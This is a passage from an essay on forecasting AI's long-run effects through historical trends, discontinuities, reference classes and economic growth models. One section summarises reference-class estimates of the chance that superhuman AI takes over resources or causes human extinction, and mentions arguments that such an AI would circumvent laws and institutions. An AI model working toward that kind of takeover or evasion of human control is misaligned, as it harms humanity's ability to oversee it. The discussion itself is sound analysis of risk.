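Economists still disagree about how much of the 1970s it explains. Oil prices quadrupled after October 1973 and tripled again from 1979, which would have raised both inflation and unemployment anyway. Sergi and his coauthors describe how Keynesian economists defended their models by arguing that the parameters had stayed stable and that adding supply shocks explained the decade better. In *The Lucas Critique and the Volcker Deflation*, Blanchard looked for shifts after the Federal Reserve changed its policy in October 1979. He found little direct effect on the Phillips curve until at least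 1982 but a substantial one on the relationship between short-term and long-term interest rates, which suggests that bond traders adjusted faster than the people who set wages and prices.

So the critique identifies a real danger without giving its size or date. But this break was partly foreseeable. Edmund Phelps in 1967 and Milton Friedman in 1968 warned that people would learn to expect inflation and that the trade-off would worsen. They reached this conclusion by considering why the relationship held, since the data still showed it holding.

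### Conditions missing from the data

US mortgage models before 2008 were built on little evidence of how subprime loans (loans to borrowers with poor credit) perform when house prices fall. The country had seen no large nationwide fall since the 1930s, and detailed records of subprime loans came mostly from years when prices were rising. Rising prices hide risky lending. Suppose a family borrows $190,000 to buy a $200,000 house and then loses its income. If the house is now worth $220,000, the family can sell it and repay the loan. If the price has fallen by 27 percent, as average US prices did between 2006 and 2012, the house is worth $146,000 and a sale leaves the family $44,000 in debt.

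Loan data from years of rising house prices include many borrowers who got into trouble but few who could not repay by selling their homes. A model can therefore fit those years very well and still give no reliable estimate of defaults in a slump. Investors also spread their money across loans from many states, which had protected them from regional slumps but did little against a national one.

*Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis* (Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues, 2008) used records from Massachusetts, where house prices had fallen in the early 1990s, and concluded that analysts could have known from existing data that a large fall would cause many foreclosures. Most of them did know, but thought such a fall unlikely. In 2005, analysts at Lehman Brothers gave a 5 percent probability to a "meltdown" in which prices fell by 5 percent a year for three years, a total of 14 percent and about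 half of the fall that followed. Analysts mainly misjudged how likely and how large a fall would be, and a short record of rising prices was poor evidence about either.

### A new cause, and how often technologies jump

Until 1858, the fastest way to send a message between New York and London was by ship, which took more than a week. Ships had been getting gradually faster, but nobody would have predicted the transatlantic telegraph by studying their speeds. Grace reports that the first cable took 16 hours to transmit 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would still have arrived sooner by ship. The cable broke the trend only for short messages, and it failed after about a month. A lasting one followed in 1866.

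Some new causes are visible before they affect the trend. Airplanes were improving faster than ships for years, but they could not set a record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles nonstop. Two pilots managed it in 1919, traveling about four times as fast as the best liner. Grace makes a similar point about the first intercontinental missile in 1957. A missile needs a very high speed to coast that far, so anyone watching rocket speeds could have predicted a jump once rockets had the range. A forecaster who follows only the current record holder will miss a rival that is improving faster from a lower level.

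AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) tried to find out how common such jumps are. The research group collected suggestions of technologies that might have advanced abruptly, chose measures of their performance, and compared each new data point with the earlier trend. For example, if a measure stood at 600 and was rising by 2 a year, but reached 800 five years later, it made 100 years of progress in 5, which the group counted as a 95-year discontinuity.

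Of 38 trends, 20 had at least one jump of ten years or more. Many of these came from patchy data, so the group also judged which jumps clearly departed from a well-established trend. Ten events caused such jumps of more than a century, affecting 12 of the 38 trends. One was the atomic bomb. Explosives had become about four times as powerful per unit of weight over a thousand years, but the first nuclear weapons were more than two thousand times as powerful per unit of weight as the best earlier explosives.

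The 32 percent is probably too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. It calls its results a "loose upper bound", though it studied some trends for only part of their history and may have missed jumps there. *A prior for technological discontinuities* lists 50 other technologies, 12 of which had big jumps. Its guess is that a closer look would confirm about a third of these, or 4 in 50, and that even this is probably too many. The two AI trends in the AI Impacts survey, in chess and image recognition, contained no jump of ten years or more, although the image data covered only a few years.

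The number of breaks also depends on which curve the forecaster expects to continue. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years early if ship sizes were growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years early on the accelerating curve. A very crude check in AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) likewise puts the Industrial Revolution almost on trend. Clements and Hendry (2010) argue in *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts* that whether a break occurs in economic modelling also depends as much on the model as on the process it describes.

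After a jump, progress often continues at a new rate. Grace counted 15 trends with a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. In 1987, a new material raised the highest known temperature for superconductivity (conducting electricity without resistance) by as much as the old trend would have in 140 years. The record had been rising by 0.4 degrees a year and afterwards rose by 5.7 a year. Grace calls the link a quick observation that needs checking, but it is a reason not to assume that progress will return to its old rate after a jump.

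### Warning signs in the data

Warning signs may appear in the data before some breaks. In *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (2009), Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues reviewed evidence from lakes, climate and other systems that can tip from one stable state to another. As such a system nears its tipping point, it recovers more slowly from small shocks. The fraction of each departure from normal that remains after one time step, *r*, rises toward 1. The variance of the departures also rises, because it equals the variance of the shocks divided by 1 − *r*². When *r* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, a departure takes about seven steps to halve instead of one, and the variance roughly quadruples.

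In an experiment published in 2011, Carpenter and colleagues gradually added predatory bass to a lake dominated by smaller fish, and saw warning signals more than a year before the food web had finished changing. This is good evidence that the signals can work, but the researchers had frequent measurements, a similar lake for comparison and a good idea of what was coming.

Forecasters usually have less data. With 50 observations, an *r* of 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.12, so an apparent rise to 0.7 from one such period to the next could easily be chance. Larger shocks also raise the variance, and longer-lasting shocks raise the autocorrelation, even when no tipping point is near. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) simulated systems that changed state purely by chance and found that the usual signals often appeared before the change.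 Someone who tests the signals only on systems that collapsed will therefore overrate them.

False alarms are a serious problem if tipping points are rare. Suppose 5 of 100 systems are approaching one, and a test detects 4 of them but also gives a false alarm for 10 percent of the other 95. Only 4 of its about 14 warnings would be correct, which may justify closer monitoring but not an expensive response. The test would also miss most of the breaks in this section, because they didn't require the old pattern to become unstable first. For example, engineers could lay a telegraph cable while the speed of ships remained stable.

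### Forecasting after a break

Forecasters often have to adapt to breaks they did not foresee. Hendry and Mizon (2012) observe that almost none of the structural models used by central banks and other government agencies predicted the financial crisis and the recession that followed. Clements and Hendry call unexpected "location shifts" (changes in the average level or growth rate) "the key culprit" in forecasts that go badly wrong.

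The invented town from the weather example shows why. The best forecast there carries over a fraction *r* of today's departure from the average temperature. Suppose the average rises permanently by *D* degrees and the forecaster doesn't notice. Every forecast still predicts a return toward the old average, so it is too low by *D*(1 − *r*) on average. For a rise of 3°C, that is 0.6°C one day ahead and 2.7°C ten days ahead. This bias does not cancel out over many forecasts. If the temperature had only become more variable, the errors would be larger but would still average zero.

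A persistence forecast doesn't use the old average, so it has no such bias once the shift is complete. This may help explain why simple forecasts so often beat economists' models. But persistence is noisier. Its mean squared error is still 2*V*(1 − *r*), where *V* is the variance. The outdated blend's error was *V*(1 − *r*²), and the shift adds *D*²(1 − *r*)² to it. Persistence is better only if *D*² is greater than *V*, which here means a rise of more than 5°C. After a rise of 3°C, the outdated blend would still do better.

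Forecasters can also keep their model and add its latest error to the next forecast. If the errors are independent with variance *s*², the uncorrected forecast has a mean squared error of *s*² + *D*² after a shift of *D*. The corrected forecast has a mean squared error of 2*s*², because it carries over the chance part of the last error. Averaging the last four errors reduces this to 1.25*s*², but the correction then takes four periods to absorb the whole shift.

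Discarding the data from before the break involves a similar trade-off. *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2006) shows that keeping some of it can improve forecasts, especially if the break was small or recent. Suppose economic growth varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and its average shifted by *D* points ten years ago, after 40 stable years. As an estimate of the new average, the average of the last ten years has a mean squared error of 4/10, or 0.4. The average of all 50 years has an error of 4/50 + (0.8*D*)², which is lower if *D* is less than about 0.7. If AI raised average growth from 2 to 2.5 percent, an economist forecasting ten years later would therefore still do better, on average, by using all 50 years.

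That calculation assumes the economist knows when the break happened. Boot and Pick (2017), in *A near optimal test for structural breaks when forecasting*, find that if the date is unknown, a break may have to be up to three times as large before discarding the earlier data improves the forecast. Across many economic and financial series, they found that breaks large enough to matter for forecasting were two to three times rarer than a standard test suggested. Reacting to every apparent break is therefore also a mistake. A moderate change in growth could last for years before the growth figures alone justified a new forecast.

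### Checks on a projection

A forecaster can look for several of these weaknesses before the data show any change:

- What causes the pattern, and will that cause keep operating? This includes looking for a rival technology that is improving faster, even if it is still far behind.
- Can the inputs keep growing? A trend that requires spending to double every year needs about 1,000 times the current budget after ten years.
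- Do the data include the conditions that the forecast depends on? If they contain no large fall in house prices, they are weak evidence about what would happen in one.
- How will people react once they expect the pattern to continue, or once a government starts to rely on it?

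## Which past events should AI be compared with?

Those checks apply once a forecaster has chosen a pattern to project, but people who argue about AI often disagree about which pattern to choose. They disagree, for example, about whether AI belongs with Jones's nine great inventions or with farming and industry. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Any event belongs to many classes of past events, and an outcome may be common in one class and rare in another.

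John Venn described the reference class problem in 1866. Reichenbach, who defended induction as the best bet available, advised forecasters to use the narrowest class for which they have reliable statistics. Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that the problem arises on every major account of probability, so defining probability differently does not avoid it.

### One man in three classes

Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, illustrate the problem with a puzzle from legal philosophy. A thousand people attend a rodeo, and only ten of them pay. One of the thousand, Alfred, is a Canadian and a former Boy Scout. The chance that he failed to pay is 99 percent if he is compared with everyone at the rodeo. It is 10 percent if he is compared with the former scouts, since nine of the ten paid, and 33 percent if he is compared with the Canadians, since two of the three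 paid. Reichenbach's advice doesn't help, because the narrowest class, Canadian former scouts, contains only Alfred.

(These particular numbers happen to give Alfred away. Nine scouts and two Canadians make eleven payers, but only ten people paid, so one payer must be both, and only Alfred is both. If eleven people had paid, the puzzle would stand.)

Some reference classes are still clearly better than others. The historian John Hope Franklin, who was Black, belonged to a club in Washington where most of the attendants were Black and few members were. A white woman there handed him her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. All the attendants wore uniforms and he did not, so anyone who judged by clothing instead of race would have known he wasn't an attendant.

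Roth and Tolbert show that the problem shrinks when forecasters make many predictions. Suppose one model gives 1,000 hospital patients an average 30 percent chance of being readmitted, and another gives them 60 percent. The hospital can count how many come back, and whatever the count, at least one model will be badly wrong about that group. So two models can't keep disagreeing this much about large numbers of patients and both fit the data. But this doesn't help with a single patient, or with an event like the arrival of human-level AI, which will happen at most once.

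### Where the outside view works

A forecaster who relies on the record of similar cases takes the outside view. The inside view starts from the details of the case at hand, such as the plan, the people and the obstacles ahead. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, a 1993 paper by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, argued that people tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past, which makes their forecasts too optimistic.

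Kahneman had seen this happen in a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. The members guessed that they needed another 18 to 30 months. One of them then asked the team's curriculum expert how long similar teams had taken from the same stage. He recalled that about 40 percent had given up and that none of the others had finished in less than seven years. He also thought this team was slightly below average. The team carried on, finished eight years later, and produced a curriculum that schools rarely used. The expert had known this history but hadn't thought of it when he made his own guess.

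*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg 2006) reports the same kind of error in transport projects. On average, railways cost 44.7 percent more than forecast, bridges and tunnels 33.8 percent more, and roads 20.4 percent more. Railways also attracted 51.4 percent fewer passengers than forecast. Suppose planners expect a railway to cost 100 and bring benefits of 150. If both forecasts are wrong by the average amount, and benefits are proportional to passengers, the railway will cost about 145 and bring benefits of about 73, roughly half its cost.

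Flyvbjerg blames the low cost forecasts on optimism, along with planners who deliberately understated costs to get their projects approved. He doesn't think poor data or poor models were the main cause. Errors from those sources should average out near zero and shrink as forecasters learn, but the forecasts were consistently too low and had not improved in 70 years.

Because the errors were consistent, planners could correct for them. In reference class forecasting, they collect data on similar finished projects, work out the distribution of cost overruns, and place the new project in that distribution. *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) calculates that planners should add 40 percent to the forecast cost of a railway if investors will accept a 50 percent chance of an overrun. The method also widens the range of likely outcomes to match the range among past projects. The British government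 adopted it for large transport projects in 2004, and *The Oxford Olympics Study 2016* (2016) lists the Netherlands, Hong Kong, Denmark and Switzerland among its other users.

The method suits railways because planners have built many and can compare their forecast and final costs. The causes of the errors were also stable, since promoters remained optimistic and had the same reasons to understate costs. Flyvbjerg accepts that the outside view can miss unprecedented outcomes, and that a suitable reference class is harder to find for unfamiliar technologies. According to *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013), getting valid data on past projects is the hardest part of the method even for ordinary infrastructure.

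Forecasters of AI's long-run effects have a handful of loosely similar cases, and they disagree about whether the same causes apply to AI. The outside view's success with railways is therefore only weak evidence that it will work for AI.

### Reference classes for an AI catastrophe

Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023) applies the method to AI anyway. It uses six reference classes to set starting probabilities for human extinction caused by superhuman AI, and starting estimates of the share of humanity's resources that such an AI would control. One class, governments and corporations, bears only on the control of resources. The table gives his estimates of the chance of extinction within 50 years from the other five.

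| Reference class | Range of estimates | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly capable species | 0–67% | 6.69% | 0.524% |
| Other alleged extinction threats | 0–0.056% | 0.0054% | 0.0004% |
| Past inventions that seemed threatening | 0.61–6.33% | 3.94% | 2.78% |
| Harm from AI systems so far | 0–0.104% | 0.072% | 0.139% |
| Serious defects in products | Near 0–58.5% | 2.29% | 0.065% |

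He gave the most weight to newly capable species, because people already compare AI with the arrival of humans and arguments about what intelligent machines would do should also apply to intelligent animals. But animals died out through hunting and disease, which may have little to do with AI. He gave the next most weight to other alleged threats, such as asteroids and biological weapons. Estimates based on these threats are probably too low for AI, which might pursue goals, unlike an asteroid.

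Past inventions are the most obvious comparison for AI, but none has caused human extinction, so any estimate of AI's extinction risk depends heavily on the prior. Freitas-Groff used a variant of Laplace's rule that gives a chance of 0.5/(*n* + 1) after *n* threatening inventions that did not cause extinction. The estimate is 4.5 percent if the forecaster counts 10 past inventions as threatening and 0.5 percent if the forecaster counts 100.

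Freitas-Groff rightly calls the exercise rough. The geometric mean for harm from AI systems is higher than the highest estimate in its range, which must be an error. For newly capable species, a later passage in the same document gives means of 8.2 and 0.9 percent for what appears to be the same calculation. The figures are more useful as an illustration of the method than as forecasts.

The estimates range from 0 to 67 percent because the reference class can itself be drawn in several ways. The highest figure is the share of large-animal genera that died out soon after humans arrived. But humans are only one clever species, and Freitas-Groff knows of no other whose arrival caused widespread extinctions. Averaging the human figure across the four genera of great apes gives 17 percent, and averaging it across all 72 genera of primates gives 0.9 percent. The zero comes from plant-eating mammals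 that people brought to islands, which apparently did not raise the extinction risk of the birds there. To choose among these figures, a forecaster has to decide whether AI is more like humans, great apes in general, primates in general or the plant-eating mammals.

Freitas-Groff also had to convert extinctions that took thousands of years into a figure for 50 years. If AI acts as slowly as a biological species, it will cause almost no extinctions in that time. If its pace depends on how much computation it performs, it could do in 50 years what humans did in those millennia. He combined the two assumptions. His estimate therefore starts from the history of animals but depends partly on an inside-view judgment about how fast AI will act.

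### Two averages of the same estimates

For newly capable species, the arithmetic mean is almost 13 times the geometric mean, although both summarize the same estimates. The arithmetic mean adds the estimates and divides by how many there are, so the largest ones dominate it. The geometric mean multiplies *n* estimates and takes the *n*th root, which amounts to averaging their orders of magnitude. (Freitas-Groff applied it to odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), instead of to probabilities.)

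Half of all species of large animals died out soon after humans arrived. From this he gets estimates of 50 percent for humans alone, 6.25 percent if the losses are spread over eight species of great apes, and 0.11 percent if spread over 450 species of primates. His table gives these three estimates equal weight and adds an invented fourth.

| Estimates | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds, as a probability |
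|---|---|---|
| 50%, 6.25%, 0.11% | 18.8% | 4.0% |
| The same, plus one in a million | 14.1% | 0.29% |
| The same, plus one in a billion | 14.1% | 0.05% |

Changing the fourth estimate from one in a million to one in a billion barely affects the arithmetic mean but cuts the geometric mean by more than four fifths. A single estimate of zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Freitas-Groff replaced zeros with the next-lowest figure.

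Which average is better depends on what the estimates represent. Suppose someone thinks the risk is equally likely to be 10 percent or one in a million. Their overall probability of disaster is then the arithmetic mean, about 5 percent. The geometric mean is better if the estimates are imprecise measurements of a single quantity, each as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low.

Freitas-Groff's species estimates seem more like rival hypotheses, since they differ mainly over what AI resembles. That favors the arithmetic mean, but the result then depends on the weight given to the highest estimates. An estimate of 67 percent with a weight of one tenth adds 6.7 percentage points to the average. It would therefore help people who disagree about the average to discuss how closely AI resembles the arrival of humans.

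The arithmetic mean across all his reference classes for extinction is 3.75 percent, and the geometric mean is 0.032 percent, more than a hundred times lower. His estimates for the share of resources under AI control were much higher, with means of about 16 and 26 percent. He concludes that these classes give a reason for concern about AI, although most of them don't suggest that extinction is more likely than not.

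### Is AI too different to compare?

Some people reject all comparisons with past events because AI is different. When others argue that new technologies have rarely caused catastrophes, they reply that none of those technologies was smarter than people. They also argue that a sufficiently intelligent machine would find a way around the laws and slow-moving institutions that have held back earlier inventions. Nobody has built such a machine, so they can assume it has whatever properties would support their argument. Critics object that this makes the claim untestable, because neither the historical record nor the behavior of current AI could count against it.

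The objection works against people who dismiss every comparison, but some differences matter. Electricity and television could not do most of people's mental work, so the fact that they didn't replace it is little evidence about a technology that might be able to do that work. Researchers can also test this difference by measuring which mental tasks AI models perform. Someone who sets a comparison aside should name the difference, explain why it would change the outcome, and say what evidence would show they were wrong.

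The historian Adam Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, worries that people are too fond of historical comparisons. In his view, people who are uncertain about the present turn to history and settle on a story that ends well. They compare the present with fascism, which was defeated, or with the nuclear arms race, which governments contained. They talk more about the Manhattan Project, the US program that built the first atomic bombs, than about Hiroshima and Nagasaki. As a result, he thinks, they underestimate both the danger and how new the situation is.

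Tooze is probably right that people prefer stories with tolerable endings, which would bias any base rate they drew from those stories. But comparisons can also be alarming, as Freitas-Groff's figures for large animals show. Tooze also has a specific objection to the Manhattan Project analogy, which is that profit and elaborate finance drive the AI race. He cites a colleague's remark that ending the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market. This is a strong reason to doubt predictions from the analogy about whether governments will stop AI development, but it matters much less for other questions, such as whether a dangerous technology can be kept secret.

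People now use the term "outside view" for much more than reference classes, including extending a trend, deferring to experts, and feeling that a claim sounds too much like science fiction. Any of these may be sensible, but Flyvbjerg's evidence supports only forecasts drawn from many closely similar cases. As a rough test, a forecaster is drawing an analogy if AI differs from the past cases more than they differ from one another. Most historical comparisons with AI are analogies by this test, so forecasters should expect them to be less reliable.

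### How assumptions about history divide the camps

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that views about history divide people more than technical facts about AI do. They contrast "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, with "skeptics", who doubt it. The two groups disagree about whether a machine can be intelligent, how far ahead anyone can usefully predict technology, and whether technological progress will speed up, hold steady or stall.

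The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis disagree because of such assumptions, despite sharing much of the same evidence. Modis's research supplied much of the data for Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*. Kurzweil thinks each technology follows an S-curve, but new technologies keep replacing old ones, so overall progress is exponential. Modis thinks overall progress also follows an S-curve, and that the world is somewhere in the middle of it. The data could hardly settle this disagreement, since an S-curve well below its ceiling looks exponential.

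People have made wrong forecasts with both kinds of curve. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72 percent of the population, though he didn't regard the figure as a firm prediction. Internet use in the United States is now about 92 percent and still rising. A century earlier, the historian Henry Adams used the growth of coal production to predict that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

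Fisher and Severini think that transformationalists have more to prove, because they must show that machine intelligence is possible, that the historical process stays much the same over long periods, and that technology will keep growing exponentially. This is a serious problem for anyone who calls the transformation inevitable, but less of one for people who only think it fairly likely. If the three claims had probabilities of 90, 70 and 50 percent, each given the ones before it, the chance that all three are true would be about 32 percent, which is far too high to ignore. AI might also transform society without exponential progress in technology as a whole.

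Technical facts probably matter more than Fisher and Severini allow, because they help determine which past cases AI resembles. If AI models could work only under close supervision, they would be more like earlier office software than a new kind of worker. But models already complete tasks that take skilled people hours. Their effect on the economy depends on how far this ability extends, whether or not philosophers call it intelligence.

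### Using several classes at once

Each side can keep proposing the reference class that suits it, a game known as "reference-class tennis", and one response is to give up on reference classes. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that listing them shows which ones a person must rely on to reach a high or low estimate. He treats the results as a starting point that people should adjust for what they know about AI itself.

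Forecasters should decide what belongs in a reference class before they look at the outcomes. This rules out classes defined by their members' effects, such as "technologies that reorganized civilization". "Technologies that most workplaces adopted within 30 years" would be acceptable, and people who disagree about AI could agree on which technologies belong in it.

They should then give each class a weight and a reason for it. The nine inventions apparently did not raise long-run growth, so Laplace's rule applied to that class gives a 1 in 11 chance, or 9 percent, that AI will. Both changes in the mode of production were followed by faster growth, so that class gives a chance of 3 in 4. Putting 80 percent of the weight on the inventions gives an overall chance of 22 percent, equal weights give 42 percent, and putting 20 percent on the inventions gives 62 percent. The classes are too small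 for these numbers to be very reliable, but two people who write them down can see that they disagree about the weights. They can then discuss their reasons, such as whether AI will still need human workers alongside it.

The *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) advises planners to depart from the outside view only if they have "very robust, reliable and clear evidence" that their project is more or less risky than past ones. That standard is sensible for a tram line, because the evidence from past projects is strong, but it would be too strict for AI. A single new invention that raised growth would lift the base rate from 9 percent to 17 percent, whereas one more railway would hardly change an average over many railways. Because the base rate for AI is so weak, forecasters should be willing to move far from it on fairly modest evidence about AI.

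Nobody can rerun the arrival of AI, but some of that evidence can come from smaller questions. For example, forecasters can predict employment in each of 200 occupations over the next three years. Someone who compares AI with earlier office software should give different forecasts for many of those occupations than someone who compares it with a new supply of workers. The results would count against at least one of the comparisons, as they did for the two models of hospital patients.

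## Does economic history point to steady growth or to another acceleration?

The choice of past pattern matters more for forecasts of economic growth than for almost anything else in the debate about AI. Halperin's November 2026 essay *Macrohistory in Six Facts* charts how long the world economy has taken to double over the past million years. The doubling time falls from about 100,000 years to about 35. Halperin offers two ways to continue the chart, with growth either staying at the steady 2 percent a year of the US record or continuing to accelerate. He asks readers, "Which prior do you want to anchor to?" and does not choose one himself.

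These two records measure different quantities. The 2 percent is growth in output per person in one rich country, while the acceleration is in total world output, which also rises with population. Before the Industrial Revolution, nearly all of the increase in world output came from population growth. When wages rose, more children survived, and the larger population drove wages back down. Growth in total output could therefore speed up for thousands of years without making the average person much richer.

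Even within the American record, the average growth rate depends on the starting date. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, puts average growth in US output per person since 1820 at 1.7 percent a year. If the last 150 of those years averaged 2 percent, the first 50 averaged about 0.8 percent.

### People, ideas and infinity

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, explains the long acceleration with a feedback from people to ideas and back to people. With a fixed amount of land, output is

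*A* × *p*^*a*,

where *A* is the level of technology, *p* is population and *a* is a number below 1. More people on the same land produce more in total but less each. Kremer assumes that population grows until income per person falls to the level at which people just replace themselves. Better technology then supports more people, and if *a* is two thirds, a 1 percent improvement supports about 3 percent more of them.

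The other half of the feedback comes from the nature of ideas. A plow costs no more to invent if a million farmers will copy it than if a hundred will. If each person has the same chance *g* of inventing something useful, technology grows at the rate *gp*, and population grows at the rate

*gp*/(1 − *a*).

In this model, the growth rate doubles whenever population doubles, instead of staying constant as in exponential growth. Each doubling therefore takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 1,000 years, the next take 500, 250, 125 and so on. These times add up to 2,000 years, so the model's population becomes infinite after 2,000 years. Von Foerster's joke forecast of infinite population, whose date has now passed, used a similar equation.

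The table compares Kremer's data with the equation. The last column shows the 1750 growth rate scaled in proportion to population.

| Year | Population (millions) | Growth from then on (% a year) | Growth if proportional to population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.005 | 0.002 |
| 4000 BC | 7 | 0.069 | 0.004 |
| 1000 BC | 50 | 0.139 | 0.031 |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.056 | 0.105 |
| 1000 | 265 | 0.189 | 0.164 |
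| 1500 | 425 | 0.249 | 0.263 |
| 1750 | 720 | 0.446 | 0.446 |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.831 | 1.007 |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.015 | 1.871 |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.810 | 2.758 |

From 1000 to 1960 the fit is impressive for an equation with one adjustable number, although these rows skip the Mongol invasions and the Black Death, when population stagnated or fell. The fit is poor for earlier dates. Population grew slightly faster in 4000 BC than in AD 1, even though it was 24 times as large by AD 1. Kremer has separate evidence from societies that had no contact with one another. Those that started with more people had faster technological change afterwards, but there are only a handful of such societies.

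The equation failed after 1960 because richer people had fewer children. In Kremer's fuller model, population lags behind technology, so incomes gradually rise, and population growth slows once they are high. This broke the feedback loop because more output no longer led to more people. Some economists think AI could restore it. If AI systems can do research, a richer economy can add researchers without population growth. In his Open Philanthropy report, Davidson gives this as one of his main reasons for taking explosive growth seriously. It is a better reason than the historical curve alone because it explains why growth could accelerate.

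### Growth in steps, and growth with accidents

The economist Robin Hanson fitted the same history with a series of growth modes. His model adds several exponential curves, all present from the beginning, each starting smaller than the last but growing faster. A sector that starts at a thousandth the size of the rest of the economy can go unnoticed for a long time. If it grows at 1 percent a year and the rest grows at 0.1 percent, it takes about 770 years to reach the same size, and after that the economy's overall growth rate moves closer and closer to 1 percent. On this account, farming and industry each came to dominate the economy this way.

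Hanson then projected the next mode from the earlier ones. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* quotes his conclusion that within a century the economy could enter a mode with a doubling time of "roughly two weeks or less". Even a slow new mode that doubled output every two years would produce 20 doublings in 40 years, more than any earlier mode did. But the three modes so far give only two jumps to extrapolate from, so the size of the next jump is close to a guess.

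Roodman's model is smoother than Hanson's and adds chance. Without the chance, the growth rate is

*s* × *y*^*B*,

where *y* is world output, *s* is a constant and *B* measures how strongly growth responds to size. With *B* at zero, growth is exponential. Any positive *B* leads to infinity in a finite time. Random shocks, such as an epidemic that delays an invention by centuries, speed growth up or slow it down along the way. Using output since 10,000 BC, Roodman estimates *B* at 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46 percent. The median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047, and the chance that it never does is about 1 in 10^69.

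That last number is a probability within the model, so it doesn't account for the chance that the model is wrong. Recent growth suggests that the model's date for infinite output is at least too early. Without the shocks and depreciation, output becomes infinite in 1/(*B* × the current growth rate) years. For that to happen 28 years after 2019, the world economy would have had to be growing at about 6.5 percent a year. It doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is 3.7 percent a year and would put infinite output around 2069.

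Roodman thinks that growth may rise a great deal, most plausibly because of AI, or that the economy may collapse if it destroys natural resources it depends on. He doesn't expect infinite output, which would break the laws of physics. He also argues that standard growth models don't readily explain the steady 2 percent. If every input grows out of past output, steady growth almost never occurs in these models, so economists usually assume that something outside the model grows steadily. Population is the natural candidate, but US population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s without a matching fall in the growth of income. The lack of a simple explanation for steady growth is a good reason not to count on it lasting, but no particular reason to expect an explosion next, since growth could also slow.

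### How good are the old figures?

All three models rely on estimates for periods without economic records. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced some of these estimates and found that Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC seem to come from one speculative paragraph in an older book. Later series can have the same problem. For example, DeLong (1998) estimated world output over a million years using population figures that match Kremer's.

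Errors in estimates of ancient population can make a slowdown in growth look like an acceleration. Kremer's figures imply that world population grew by about 0.038 percent a year from 10,000 BC to AD 1 and by 0.061 percent a year from AD 1 to 1500. If the true population in AD 1 was one and a half times his estimate, the rates become 0.042 and 0.034 percent, which means growth slowed.

Garfinkel looked at several other datasets, including archaeological ones, and concluded that the best of them are weak evidence against a steady acceleration. He finds it at least as plausible that growth changed once, in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution. He also thinks Kremer's model overstates how much innovation contributed to growth before then, and that it may no longer predict growth going to infinity if researchers estimate one of its main parameters from recent data.

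The longest reply to Garfinkel's essay accepts that the figures before 1500 are too noisy to show much. But it argues that discarding them also removes evidence against continuous acceleration, and that growth did keep speeding up after 1500, when the data are better. The commenter adds that a model with three separate growth rates and two switching dates has more parameters, so it should fit better even if it is wrong. Another commenter gives the parameter count less weight, because there are concrete accounts of what farming and steam power changed but only vague ones of a smooth buildup of knowledge. A further reply points out that any curve fits if every miss is treated as random error. Misses that all fall on the same side are a sign that the curve is wrong, and those of Kremer's equation have done so since the 1960s.

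Garfinkel seems right that the acceleration since 1500 is well established, while the claim that it belongs to a 10,000-year-old pattern rests mostly on guesses. The Industrial Revolution is then the only acceleration with good data, so the case for another depends heavily on how much a single precedent can show.

### How big was the Industrial Revolution?

In *Is the Industrial Revolution a good precedent for explosive economic growth today?*, Clancy (2026) reports that UK output per person grew by about 0.07 percent a year from 1252 to 1652. Growth then picked up, and from 1850 to 1913 it held at about 1.02 percent, roughly 15 times the earlier rate. People who expect AI to bring growth above 20 percent often cite this acceleration to answer skeptics, arguing that skeptics in the 1700s would have been just as incredulous and would have been wrong.

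Clancy replies that growth at ten times the average rate was much less unusual before the Industrial Revolution. Ten times 0.07 percent is only 0.7 percent, and annual growth often exceeded that, whereas a year at ten times the modern world average is much rarer. Invented but reasonable numbers illustrate the difference. If bad harvests and epidemics gave yearly growth a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, growth would have reached 0.7 percent in about 45 percent of years. In a modern economy with average growth of 2 percent and a standard deviation of 2 points, a year at 20 percent would be nine standard deviations above average.

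He therefore measures the acceleration against the year-to-year variation in growth. An acceleration of the same number of standard deviations today would raise growth in the leading economies to about 2.8 percent. The table compares this with two other ways of applying the precedent to an economy growing at 2 percent.

| What stays the same as in the Industrial Revolution | New growth rate |
|---|---|
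| Growth multiplies by 14.6 | 29% |
| Growth rises by 0.95 percentage points | 2.95% |
| Growth rises by as many standard deviations | about 2.8% |

Clancy's answer is close to what you get by adding the same number of percentage points. He is right that the multiple is misleading. It is so large mainly because the starting rate was close to zero. If the earlier rate had been 0.035 percent, the multiple would have been 29, although hardly anyone alive at the time could have noticed the difference.

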